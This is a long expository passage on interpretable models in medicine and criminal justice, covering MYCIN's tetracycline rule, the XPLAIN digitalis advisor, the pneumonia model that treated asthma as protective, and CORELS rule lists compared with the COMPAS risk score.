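The best-known example is a rule about the antibiotic tetracycline. William Clancey, who joined the MYCIN project in 1975, was trying to turn its rules into material for GUIDON, a program for teaching medical students. His *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, gives the rule as "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." The drug settles in developing bones, a process called chelation, and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN could apply the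 rule without this reason, so nobody had included it.

For a six-year-old, MYCIN could therefore give a trace explanation (the rule applied because of the patient's age) but not a justification, which would have had to mention the teeth.

The difference matters most when a rule gives bad advice. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, an earlier version of the same article, Clancey (1982) imagines a child with a possibly fatal infection. A doctor might have to prescribe tetracycline even though it would stain the child's teeth. "You can deliberately break the rule because you understand it," Clancey writes. Someone who has seen only the rule and the child's age has no basis for making the exception.

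It is less clear how much justification is enough. Clancey expands the tetracycline rule into a chain of reasons. The drug is deposited in growing bone, the teeth become discolored, this is an undesirable change in the body, and so the doctor does not prescribe the drug. One can ask for a reason behind each step, and the answers soon reach the theory of chemical bonds. Most people are satisfied long before that, because they need no reason for not wanting discolored teeth. Doctors often could not justify rules they followed, or did so slowly and tentatively. A satisfying explanation may also be false. Medical students learned to associate low glucose in the spinal fluid with bacterial meningitis by imagining bacteria eating the glucose. Research had discredited that account, but it remained a good way to remember the rule.

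### Structure, strategy and support

Clancey sorted the missing knowledge into three kinds, using as his example a rule about meningitis in patients who take steroids. If the meningitis is bacterial and the evidence of its cause is only circumstantial, the rule suggests *E. coli* with a factor of 0.4 and two other organisms with lower factors.

Support is the justification for the rule. Steroids weaken the immune system, so bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body can cause an infection. Structure is the arrangement of the medical concepts. Steroid use is one of several conditions that weaken a patient's defenses, bacterial meningitis is a kind of meningitis, and *E. coli* is one of its unusual causes. Strategy is the plan for deciding what to consider next. For example, a doctor may ask early on about anything that widens the range of possible causes, such as weakened defenses.

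The people who wrote MYCIN's rules had used some of this knowledge without stating it. A rule about alcoholics first checks that the patient is older than 17, because its writer assumed that children are not alcoholics. The steroid rule checks for meningitis before checking whether it is bacterial, so MYCIN narrows down the disease from general to specific, as a doctor might. In both cases only the order of the conditions reflects the reason, and a replay can show that order but not that anyone chose it for a reason.

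In other cases, the order of questions had no medical reason. MYCIN tried the rules for a given goal in numerical order, and the numbers reflected when the authors had entered them. It might ask about alcoholism before steroids only because the alcoholism rule was number 535 and the steroid rule number 543. A student who saw only the sequence of questions could easily mistake both kinds of order for medical strategy. The individual rules were readable, but a reader could not tell from them which features the authors had intended.

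Clancey wrote a program to supply some of the missing support by relating MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis to the usual course of an infection, in which organisms enter the body, travel to a site, multiply and cause symptoms. The program's explanation for the rule about alcoholics was that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and also weakens the patient's defenses. The reader had to work out how the organisms get from the lungs to the brain. Clancey also rebuilt the rules in a new system, NEOMYCIN, which kept the medical facts separate from the strategy for using them.

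### XPLAIN and the heart drug

William Swartout instead had a computer write the program and record the reasons as it did so. He tested this on a program from MIT that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a drug that strengthens and steadies the heartbeat. The right dose is hard to find because a harmful dose is only slightly larger than a helpful one and patients differ in their sensitivity.

The old Digitalis Advisor could translate its code into English. If a doctor asked why it was asking for the calcium level in the blood, it replied that it was beginning therapy, that this involved checking sensitivities, and that it was now checking the one due to calcium. Like MYCIN's WHY, this reply lists the open goals but doesn't explain what calcium has to do with digitalis. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, compares such programs to someone who follows a recipe and may bake an excellent cake without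 knowing what the baking powder is for. In informal trials in 1979, medical students and fellows asked for the missing justification. One of them asked why the program advised temporarily reducing the dose. The reason was that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis.

XPLAIN starts with two separate bodies of knowledge. The domain model contains causal facts, such as that high calcium, low potassium and too much digitalis all make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat. The domain principles are general methods. One is that if a patient has a finding that can cause the same dangerous change as too much of a drug, the program should reduce the dose of that drug.

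An automatic programmer called the Writer starts with the goal "Administer Digitalis" and breaks it into smaller goals until it reaches operations that the computer can carry out. For the goal of anticipating toxicity, it selects the principle just described and searches the domain model for matching findings. It finds high calcium and low potassium, among others, and writes an instruction for each. To handle patients who have both, it checks that neither condition causes the other and that their effects add up, then makes the program reduce the dose twice. As it works, the Writer records which principle and which facts led to each piece of code.

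XPLAIN uses this record to answer questions. When the new program asks for the level of potassium and the doctor types "why?", the answer begins with the aim of anticipating digitalis toxicity. It then explains that low potassium and high digitalis have the same effect on the heart, which may lead to ventricular fibrillation. The program therefore reduces the dose if potassium is low. When the next question concerns calcium, a second "why?" gets a shorter answer that points out the similarity to potassium. The software that produces the English doesn't need to be especially sophisticated, and Swartout attributes the improvement mainly to the record of how the Writer derived the code.

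Deriving the program from principles also exposed a mistake in the old advisor, which had treated myxedema, a disease caused by an underactive thyroid, as another condition that makes patients more sensitive to digitalis. When Swartout tried to derive this step, it failed the requirement that the effects add up. According to the medical literature, myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug accumulates in the body, but the patient is not more sensitive to it. The old advisor should therefore have changed its estimate of how fast the drug leaves the body. Its explanation had listed the steps it took to adjust for myxedema, including a reduction factor of 0.67, but gave no hint of the error.

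XPLAIN could justify its advice only by appealing to facts and principles that its developers had supplied, and it could not justify its numbers. In one example, a patient's calcium level is 13, above the threshold of 11, so the program multiplies a dose of 0.25 by 0.8 to get 0.20. The old advisor had used a threshold of 10 and a factor of 0.75. XPLAIN could use its causal model to explain why high calcium calls for less digitalis, but the model's links have no numerical weights, so it provides no grounds for preferring either pair of numbers. XPLAIN also could not explain the check that effects add up, although Swartout recognized that this was partly a medical question. The system had rewritten only parts of the old advisor.

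Swartout considered working backward from a finished program to the reasons for it, which would have made it possible to explain programs that weren't designed to be explained. But this would need much the same medical knowledge that XPLAIN used to write the program, and the same code might fit more than one set of reasons.

### Clancey's second thoughts

Ten years after the article on MYCIN's rules, Clancey had changed his view of what a justification does. The MYCIN team had thought of a justification as objective documentation of why a rule was correct. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) prefers to call it a design rationale, an account of why people wrote the rule and what was wrong with the previous version. This account helps later users interpret and improve the rule, but does not prove it right. People can give any number of reasons for or against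 the same rule as circumstances change.

Clancey also rejected the earlier work's view of expertise, in which experts handed down knowledge, programmers wrote it as rules, and everyone else received it. Clancey still thought the division into structure, strategy and support was sound, but would now have asked students to find patients for whom MYCIN failed and explain why, instead of teaching them its rules.

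The tetracycline rule gives some support to this change of mind. Whether stained teeth are a good enough reason to withhold the drug depends on how sick the child is and which other drugs are available, and can't be decided by chemistry. But the justification also includes a factual claim, that tetracycline settles in growing bone, which is either true or false. The old advisor's assumption about myxedema was also a factual claim, and it was false regardless of the intention behind it. A design rationale that records a false belief may explain how a rule came about without giving any reason to follow it.

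Even a modest rationale like this has to come from someone who knows why the rule is there. Clancey spent many hours with MYCIN's original authors working out what their rules were for. Nobody can do the same for a rule that a program has learned from data, because no one wrote it.

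## The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk

In the mid-1990s, a program that learned rules from hospital records found that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than those without. This was true of the records, but a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit might have sent home people who needed urgent care. Unlike MYCIN's rules, this one had no human author who could explain it, so the researchers had to ask doctors what had happened to the patients.

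### Predicting who could stay at home

The program was part of a project based at the University of Pittsburgh that aimed to lower the cost of treating pneumonia. Hospital care was expensive, and patients with mild pneumonia were usually more comfortable at home, so doctors wanted a model to identify patients who could safely stay there. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight ways of building one. These included a neural network, a rule learner and logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. The data came from 14,199 adults with pneumonia in 78 American hospitals. Each record had 46 features, such as age, blood pressure and asthma, and showed whether the patient had died in the hospital. About 11 percent had. The study trained the models on 9,847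 of these patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

All the patients had been hospitalized, so the records could not show how anyone would have fared at home. Cooper and colleagues explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low probability of dying in the hospital would also have a very low probability of dying at home. They wrote that the data would ideally come from a trial that sent patients home or to the hospital at random. But such a trial would be unethical, because it would send some severely ill people home.

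*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the rule learner. One of its rules predicted low risk for patients under 23 whose blood oxygen pressure was above 47.5. When rules disagreed about a patient, the program added up the strengths of the rules on each side. It also treated a wrong prediction of low risk as a worse mistake than a wrong prediction of high risk. With the first mistake weighted 30 times as heavily as the second, it rated 1,521 test patients as low risk, about 35 percent of the total. Of these, 15 died, which matched the 1 percent death rate that the project's doctors had asked for. Ambrosino and colleagues listed as a limitation that this was the death rate for patients under hospital care.

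### How treatment made asthma look protective

Neither paper prints the asthma rule. The usual source is *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). Its first author, Rich Caruana, had worked on the project as a graduate student. He and his colleagues write that patients with asthma who developed pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. According to *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023), this explanation emerged from conversations between the computer scientists and doctors.

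An invented hospital with 2,000 pneumonia patients shows how this can happen.

| | Intensive care | Ordinary ward | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 9 of 180 died (5%) | 6 of 20 died (30%) | 15 of 200 died (7.5%) |
| Without asthma | 8 of 200 died (4%) | 192 of 1,600 died (12%) | 200 of 1,800 died (11.1%) |

Asthma makes death more likely both in intensive care and on the ordinary ward. But 90 percent of the asthma patients get intensive care, compared with 11 percent of the others, so a smaller share of them die overall. A model whose only input is whether a patient has asthma will estimate the risk of death at 7.5 percent with asthma and 11.1 percent without, and both figures are right. If the hospital concluded that asthma patients need less care and moved all 200 to the ordinary ward, about 60 would die instead of 15, assuming the 20 who were already there are typical.

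*The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of estimate a risk "under current care". It holds only while doctors treat patients as they did when the data were collected, so it no longer applies if a hospital uses it to change the treatment.

Adding treatment to the model as another feature does not reliably solve the problem. The model has to make its prediction before anyone has chosen the treatment, and the treated patients may have been sicker to begin with. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a heart disease model based on more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For one woman who smokes and takes medication for high blood pressure, it predicts an 11 percent risk over five years. If the entry for medication is changed to "no", the estimate falls to 8 percent. People who take the medication tend to have a history of high blood pressure, which the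 model does not include, so the higher estimate probably does not mean that the drug is harming her.

### The decision against the neural network

The neural networks were strong candidates for the project's planned clinical trial because they were the most accurate models. Caruana and colleagues compare models by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the bad outcome than to one who did not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. On one data set the neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77, but on the 14,199 hospital patients the difference was only about 0.02.

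Even the larger gap is less impressive than it looks. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) report that logistic regression had scored 0.83 when trained on half as many patients. They suspected that their way of selecting features had caused the later drop. The rule learner scored 0.85, not significantly different from the network's result.

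The team rejected the neural network even though they considered it the most accurate model. They reasoned that if the rule learner had picked up the asthma pattern, the network surely had too. They knew several ways to correct this, such as retraining the network without asthma patients, but they didn't know what else it had learned. Perhaps pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially intensive treatment, and the network would recommend sending them home. The 1997 paper had already noted, as a weakness of neural networks, that it is difficult "to inspect a trained network to see what it has learned". The team chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but they could correct this by changing one weight.

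### One curve for each feature

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the same 14,199 patients with a more flexible kind of readable model. A generalized additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results. Their version, called GA2M, also includes some pairs of features:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is 1 if the patient died and 0 otherwise, so E[y] is the predicted probability of death, p. The function g converts p to log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The constant β₀ is the starting score, each fⱼ is the curve for one feature, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface for a pair of features, displayed as a heat map. In logistic regression, every fⱼ must be a straight line.

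A doctor reads the model for one patient by finding the patient's value on each curve and adding the corresponding scores to a starting score of −2.2, which by itself corresponds to a risk of death of about 10 percent. Being 86 years old adds about 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If every other term were zero, the total would be about −0.85, or a 30 percent risk. Asthma is a yes-or-no feature, so it has two possible scores instead of a curve.

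The curves come from many very small decision trees. The program fits a tree that uses a single feature, adds a fraction of its output to that feature's curve, and fits further trees to the errors that remain. Once the single-feature curves are finished, it ranks all 1,035 possible pairs of features by how much they could reduce the remaining error. Caruana and colleagues kept ten pairs, for a total of 56 terms. They repeated the training on 100 resampled versions of the data, averaged the results, and used the variation among them to draw error bars.

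On the test patients, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.843 and random forests had 0.846. The additive model scored 0.854 with single-feature curves alone and 0.858 with the pairs. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary for a 2017 AAAS conference, describes the new model as matching the best of the old neural networks. These differences are small, and one data set cannot settle whether readable models are generally less accurate, a question discussed with the COMPAS case. But on this problem, the hospital would have gained no accuracy by using an opaque forest.

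The new model had again learned that asthma lowers the risk. It had also learned that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lower it, which no one in the original project had noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, received earlier or more intensive treatment. Other curves revealed oddities in the records. For example, the heart rate was recorded as 0 in 91 percent of cases because the database used 0 for both normal and missing values.

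### Why the asthma term was there

The additive model showed exactly how much the asthma term lowered a patient's predicted risk, and anyone could delete the term. But nothing in the model linked asthma to intensive care. A doctor had to find the term surprising, and someone had to know how hospitals treated pneumonia patients with asthma. A misleading term that agreed with medical expectations might have gone unnoticed.

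The curve for age has the same limitation. Risk jumps at about 67 and again at about 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump may be related to retirement, which could change people's activity or health insurance. They consider that the second may occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or may be an artifact of the model. The curve accurately describes what the model computes, but it doesn't show whether any of these explanations is right.

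The standard account of the asthma term may be incomplete. Caruana and colleagues give no figures for how many asthma patients went to intensive care or how they fared there compared with others. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* examined 2,469 intensive-care patients with severe sepsis. Of those with stable asthma, 21.6 percent died within 28 days, compared with 34.4 percent of those without asthma. Admission to intensive care cannot explain that gap, since all the patients were there. *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality*, a meta-analysis of COVID-19 patients in Spain, also found lower odds of death among hospital patients with asthma.

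Pneumonia and sepsis are different illnesses, and the sepsis figures do not adjust for differences such as age. Still, the figures are consistent with other explanations. Doctors may admit asthma patients with milder infections as a precaution, which would make the asthma group in a hospital database healthier on average. The additive model would look the same under either explanation. The assumption about home care would be risky either way, but how risky would depend on which explanation was right.

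A readable term can even encourage a false explanation. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a model of COVID-19 deaths, based on the records of more than 17 million British adults, in which current smokers appeared to have a lower risk. The model also included respiratory disease, which smoking can cause, so part of the harm from smoking was probably counted under that term instead. The researchers who built the model warned against reading its numbers as causes, but policymakers still read them that way, and France almost excluded smokers from its measures to protect vulnerable people.

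### Could a probe have found the same fault?

The asthma pattern is a weaker argument for readable models than it first appears, because researchers could easily have checked the neural network for it. They could have taken each test patient without asthma, changed that one input to "yes", and seen whether the predicted risk fell. With only 46 features, they could have tested every one this way.

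Researchers now have more systematic methods. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* (2026) recommends SHAP, which divides a prediction into a positive or negative contribution from each feature, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around a single prediction. SHAP would probably have shown that asthma lowered the predicted risk. Permutation importance, which measures how much worse a model performs when someone shuffles the values of one feature, would have shown only that asthma mattered, not whether it raised or lowered the predicted risk.

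Probes like these can mislead when features depend on one another. One feature in the pneumonia data is the number of chronic conditions a patient has, out of a list of ten that includes asthma. Changing asthma to "yes" while leaving the count at zero describes a patient who cannot exist, and the network's output for that patient may differ from its output for real ones. An average over all patients can also hide an effect that appears only in a small group. The additive model has only 56 terms, and a reader can inspect them all. *The world's oldest living culture leads the way with interpretable generative AI* (2026) applies such a model to the mental health care of Aboriginal mothers. It justifies this choice much as Rudin does, on the grounds that explanations added to an opaque model afterwards may not be faithful to it.

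The 1990s team found the problem by reading a simpler model trained for the same purpose. They inferred, without probing the network itself, that it had the same fault. A hospital could do this today even if it intended to use an opaque model, but it would miss any pattern that only the opaque model had learned.

### What deleting the term leaves behind

An editor can remove the asthma effect from an additive model by setting its values for patients with and without asthma to zero. Caruana and colleagues adjust every term to average zero over the training patients, so deleting a term does not shift the average score. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), which presents a tool for editing such models, makes this change to a pneumonia model so that asthma patients get an average risk on that feature. It calls the edit conservative because one could argue that their risk should be above average,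 but the data cannot show how far above.

Correlated features make the repair harder. Suppose two features always occur together and lower the score by a combined 0.4. The model's predictions are the same whether it assigns all 0.4 to one feature or 0.2 to each, so deleting one term could remove all of the effect, half of it, or none. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025) explains that additive models of this type handle such overlaps by training one feature's curve at a time, in rotation. This can spread an effect across several curves, making the effect easier to notice but harder to delete.

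Asthma overlaps with the count of chronic conditions, and probably with wheezing and chronic lung disease. If an editor deletes the asthma term, chronic lung disease would still lower the risk score of a patient who has both conditions. Retraining the model without the asthma feature might be worse, because the related features could absorb its effect. The editor therefore needs to check the predictions for asthma patients as well as the deleted term.

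Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023) raise a more basic objection in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* They credit the readable model with exposing the problem but criticize the decision to patch it. The model estimated patients' chances of survival with the usual hospital care, while its users wanted to know patients' chances at home. Correcting one term doesn't fix this mismatch, because all the other terms still describe patients in the hospital. This objection seems right, and it applies equally to a model with no surprising terms.

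To answer the users' question, a model has to estimate what would happen under each treatment. *From algorithms to action* (2022) explains that ordinary records can support such estimates if they include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Records of patients treated at home help but aren't enough. The 2005 study included such patients, and its neural network recommended home care for 394 of the 686 people in the test set. Of those 394, 132 had been in the hospital, and Cooper and colleagues again had to assume that they would have done as well at home.

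### Additive models in current medicine

Additive models of this kind, now often called explainable boosting machines, are common in medical research. *Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, uses one as its main model and an opaque model for comparison. *Using tree-based ensemble methods to produce a population-based mortality risk score* (2026), a study from Ontario, describes these models as giving up accuracy for explainability, but the pneumonia results showed no such loss.

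Even a visible curve may be uncertain. Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* that measuring this uncertainty has required training the model many times on resampled data, which makes it hard to know which features matter. They developed a faster way to calculate confidence intervals for each curve. These intervals help a reader distinguish a real bump from noise, but the asthma pattern was real, so it would easily pass such a test if the data contained enough patients.

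Some researchers now use the influence of treatment as a source of information. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (2025) looks for this influence in the risk curves of additive models. If doctors begin a treatment when a measurement crosses a fixed threshold, patients' risk may change abruptly at that point. Curves built from trees can reproduce the jump, while smoother models tend not to.

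Others try to prevent misleading terms from the start. Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Constrained and Uncertainty-Aware Cardiopulmonary Risk Prediction*, report that treatment and illness still distort whether unconstrained models learn that a factor raises or lowers risk. Before training on patient outcomes, their system uses published epidemiological findings to limit the weights of known risk factors. It then learns the baseline risk and the effects of new CT findings from the hospital's own data. With a suitable limit, a term like the one for asthma could not appear protective, and a doctor could look up the studies behind the limit.

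## A three-rule list compared with the COMPAS risk score

On the pneumonia data, a model that doctors could read was at least as accurate as a forest of decision trees. Similarly, in criminal justice, a list of three rules predicts new arrests about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use. Supporters of white-box models often cite this comparison. But the list and the score make similar kinds of mistakes, and being able to read the rules is not enough to decide whether a court should use them.

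### COMPAS and the Florida records

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Its maker, Northpointe, now called equivant, charges governments a subscription based on their population. According to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Risk Assessment Tool Profile*, COMPAS has 137 items on subjects such as criminal history, work, family and friends. One question on a sample form is "Was one of your parents ever sent to jail or prison?" The software uses the answers and official records to calculate scores from 1 to 10 for reoffending and other risks. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Northpointe (2012) supports using professional judgment alongside the scores.

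The company does not publish the exact formula. A Wisconsin judge relied partly on a high COMPAS score when sentencing Eric Loomis, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court (2016) considered whether this violated his right to due process, since defendants cannot check how the score is calculated. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), all seven justices allowed judges to consider the score, within limits, even though its developer says he did not design it for sentencing.

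In the same year, the news organization ProPublica published the COMPAS scores given to people in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, matched with public records of later crimes. Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016), in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would be arrested again within two years, and found that the errors differed by race.

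| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when predicting a new arrest | 63% | 59% |
| Medium or high score, among people not arrested again | 45% | 23% |
| Low score, among people who were arrested again | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica's *Machine Bias* complained that neither defendants nor the public could see what might be causing the difference. A rejoinder, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, attributed ProPublica's findings to faulty statistics and concluded that ProPublica had not shown any racial bias in COMPAS. The dispute is partly about what "fair" means. The first row of the table suggests that a medium or high score meant roughly the same thing for both groups, but the records showed more new arrests among black defendants. When rearrest rates differ, a score that means the same for both groups will usually flag more of the people who are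 not rearrested in the group with the higher rate.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important error in the files that researchers use to study reoffending within two years. The files include too many people who reoffended, which makes the reoffending rate look higher than it was. The accuracy figures below come from these records. Because the error affects every model tested on them, it matters less for comparing models than for estimating how well any of them would work in court.

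### Running two defendants through the list

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, used an algorithm called CORELS to learn this rule list from the Florida data:

```
if age is 18-20 and sex is male, predict arrest
else if age is 21-23 and prior offenses are 2-3, predict arrest
else if prior offenses are more than 3, predict arrest
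else predict no arrest
```

Suppose the first defendant is a 19-year-old man with no prior offenses. He meets the first condition, so the list predicts that he will be arrested within two years, and the program skips the remaining rules. The second defendant is a 22-year-old woman with five prior offenses. She fails the first condition because of her age and sex. She is the right age for the second condition but has too many prior offenses. She meets the third, so the list again predicts an arrest.

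Because of the words "else if", no rule after the first can be read on its own. The third rule, for example, applies to people with more than three prior offenses only if neither of the first two rules does. If the 19-year-old also had five prior offenses, the printed reason for his prediction would still be his age and sex, even though his record alone would have led to the same prediction.

In this particular list, changing the order of the first three rules could change the stated reason but never the prediction, since all three predict an arrest. In other lists the order matters more. Angelino and colleagues also trained CORELS on New York police records to predict whether officers would find a weapon on someone they had stopped and then frisked or searched. One of the resulting lists has these rules:

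```
if the reason for the stop is a suspicious object, predict weapon
else if the location is transit authority, predict weapon
else if the location is housing authority, predict no weapon
else if the stop is in Manhattan, predict weapon
else predict no weapon
```

The list predicts no weapon for a stop on housing authority property in Manhattan with no suspicious object. Swapping the third and fourth rules would change that prediction to a weapon. The fourth rule therefore applies only to stops in Manhattan that involve no suspicious object and take place on neither transit nor housing property. Readers have to keep track of all these exclusions, which they can do easily for four rules but not for forty.

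A short list also makes odd results easy to find. The Florida list predicts no arrest for a 20-year-old woman with three prior offenses, but it predicts an arrest once she turns 21, even if nothing else has changed. It is hard to think of a reason for this, and it probably results from how the algorithm grouped ages and penalized extra rules. COMPAS might contain similar oddities, but outsiders would struggle to find them.

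### How CORELS proves that a list is the best

CORELS starts with a supply of possible conditions, such as "male and aged 18 to 20". For the Florida data there were about 122. Choosing three of them in order gives almost 1.8 million possible lists, and choosing five gives about 25 billion. The algorithm looks for the list with the lowest value of

R = share of training cases the list gets wrong + λ × number of rules

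The constant λ, which the researchers choose, sets the penalty for each additional rule. In the main Florida tests, λ was 0.005 and each training set had about 6,217 people, so an extra rule had to correct more than 31 mistakes to be worth adding.

The search builds lists from the top down, using a method called branch and bound. Because the rules are joined by "else if", no later rule can change the result once an earlier one has decided a case, so mistakes made by the first rules are permanent. Suppose the best complete list so far has three rules and gets 33 percent of cases wrong. Its score is 0.33 + 3 × 0.005 = 0.345. If two opening rules already misclassify 34 percent of all the training cases, any list that begins with them will score at least 0.34 + 2 × 0.005 = 0.35. The program can discard all of those lists without examining them.

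Other bounds reduce the search further. A rule that correctly classifies less than a fraction λ of the training cases cannot belong to the best list, because deleting it would improve the list's score. If two partial lists contain the same conditions in a different order, they cover the same people, so CORELS keeps only the more accurate order. It also identifies people with identical recorded features but different outcomes. Any model that uses only these features must get some of them wrong, which sets a minimum error for every list.

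This last bound made the greatest difference on the Florida data. CORELS typically found the best list in about a second and proved it was the best in about a minute. Without the bound, the search ran for more than two hours and filled about 250 gigabytes of memory without finishing.

When the program has examined or ruled out every list, it produces a certificate of optimality, a guarantee that no list made from the supplied conditions has a lower combined score on the training data. Another list may still be more accurate on new defendants, and another kind of model might do better. Angelino and colleagues therefore tested both possibilities separately.

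### How accurate the list is

Angelino and colleagues split 6,907 records into ten parts, trained CORELS on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had been the test set. On average, the lists were right for 66.5 percent of the test cases and COMPAS for 66.0 percent, a difference much smaller than the variation between test sets. They also tried eight other learning algorithms, including logistic regression, the tree learner CART and random forests, and found no statistically significant differences in accuracy.

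None of these models is very good. About 46 percent of the people in the data reoffended, so predicting "no arrest" for everyone would be right 54 percent of the time. One possible reason such different methods perform so similarly is that the data contain little more to learn. People with the same age, sex and criminal record often have different outcomes, and no model can tell them apart without more information.

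COMPAS collects much more information than the three-rule list, but it was no more accurate. Another study, by Dressel and Farid, matched COMPAS's accuracy using only age and prior convictions. COMPAS's maker, equivant, argued in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that equal accuracy confirmed the quality of COMPAS. The company also suspected that Dressel and Farid had developed and tested their simple model on the same sample, which can make a model look better than it is. Angelino and colleagues avoided the most obvious form of this problem by testing each list on people it had not been trained on. But all of those people came from one Florida county, so the list might do worse elsewhere.

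Like COMPAS, the list is much more likely to wrongly predict an arrest for black defendants and to miss one for white defendants, and the racial pattern of errors is much the same in both. The list does not use race, and when Angelino and colleagues offered CORELS conditions that included race, none of the best lists used them. The researchers point to differences in the data, where black defendants tended to be younger and averaged 4.4 recorded crimes, compared with 2.6 for white defendants. Unlike the COMPAS formula, the list lets anyone see how such differences lead to different predictions.

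### Why the smallest accurate tree is hard to find

Every rule list can be rewritten as a decision tree, and the best tree is hard to find for the same basic reason as the best list. A question that looks useless at the top may be essential after another one.

Suppose an outcome is "yes" when exactly one of two facts, A and B, is true, and all four combinations are equally common. Splitting the cases by either fact alone leaves each group half "yes" and half "no", so the Gini impurity stays at 0.5. Splitting by both gives a perfect tree with four leaves. But an ordinary tree learner chooses each split by how much it reduces impurity immediately, so neither A nor B scores well as a first split. The learner may start with an irrelevant feature that happens to match the outcome slightly better in the training data, and end up with a larger tree.

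To avoid this, a program has to consider whole trees, and their number grows extremely fast as levels are added. With 13 yes-or-no features, a tree with three levels of questions can be filled in about 27 million ways, and one with four levels in almost 3 quadrillion. No known method avoids this growth in every case, but branch and bound can still work well on particular data sets if it discards most of the possible trees early.

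Rudin, who also worked on CORELS, describes extending the approach to optimal sparse trees, with a penalty for each leaf. Rudin writes that older methods might use 200 conditions when five would give the same accuracy. If a small tree from CART predicts badly, the cause might be the search or the size limit. When the tree is known to be the best possible at that size, more searching will not help, and the designer needs a larger model or better features.

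### Different rules with nearly the same accuracy

Even if a model is proven optimal, it may not be the only reasonable choice, because the second-best model may be almost as accurate. The Rashomon set is the set of all models whose error is within a small margin of the best model's. The name comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event, and Breiman used it for the many different models that fit the same data about equally well.

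In the ten training runs on the Florida data, CORELS used slightly different age groups from those in the list above. Seven runs typically produced a three-rule list whose second rule covered ages 21 and 22. The other three typically added a fourth rule for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offenses. The list above and the four-rule list therefore predict arrest for a 23-year-old with two prior offenses, but the three-rule list typical of the seven runs does not.

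The choice of features can matter even more. When Angelino and colleagues allowed CORELS to use only age and prior offenses, all ten runs produced the same list. It predicts an arrest for anyone with more than three prior offenses and for anyone under 25 with two or three, and no arrest for everyone else. Its accuracy is also comparable to COMPAS's. But it predicts no arrest for the 19-year-old man with no record, whereas the first list predicts an arrest. A court that used the first list could tell him which rule applied, but that rule was not needed for accurate prediction.

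If a large and varied set of models fits the data nearly equally well, at least one of them is more likely to be short enough to read easily. A designer can also choose among the models for other reasons, such as avoiding a feature that a court should not use. For some problems, however, every accurate model may be complicated.

### Rudin's case for readable models in serious decisions

Rudin argues that courts, hospitals and other institutions making high-stakes decisions should not use an opaque model if a readable one performs equally well. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy requires complexity, at least for tables of data with meaningful features, but many people accept opaque models because they believe it. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms on a fixed data set varied by at most 1 percent. Interpretable results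 helped the team correct the data and discard false assumptions, which improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

According to Rudin, COMPAS leaves out how serious the current crime is, so the judge has to combine that information with the score. A judge who does not know what the score includes might count the same fact twice or miss it. Anyone who reads the three-rule list can see that it leaves out the current crime.

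Simple models also give officials fewer chances to make mistakes. Rudin estimates that if 1 percent of the entries on a form with more than 130 items contain a typing error, more than half of all forms have at least one. equivant replies that most of the 137 items measure a person's needs and that the risk score has only six inputs. But some of those inputs summarize several answers. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) report, from the company's documentation, that the general score combines two ages with three subscales, which draw on 26 items. At the same error rate, about a quarter of these scores would use at least one wrong entry. For the list, which needs only age, sex and the number of prior offenses, the figure is about 3 percent.

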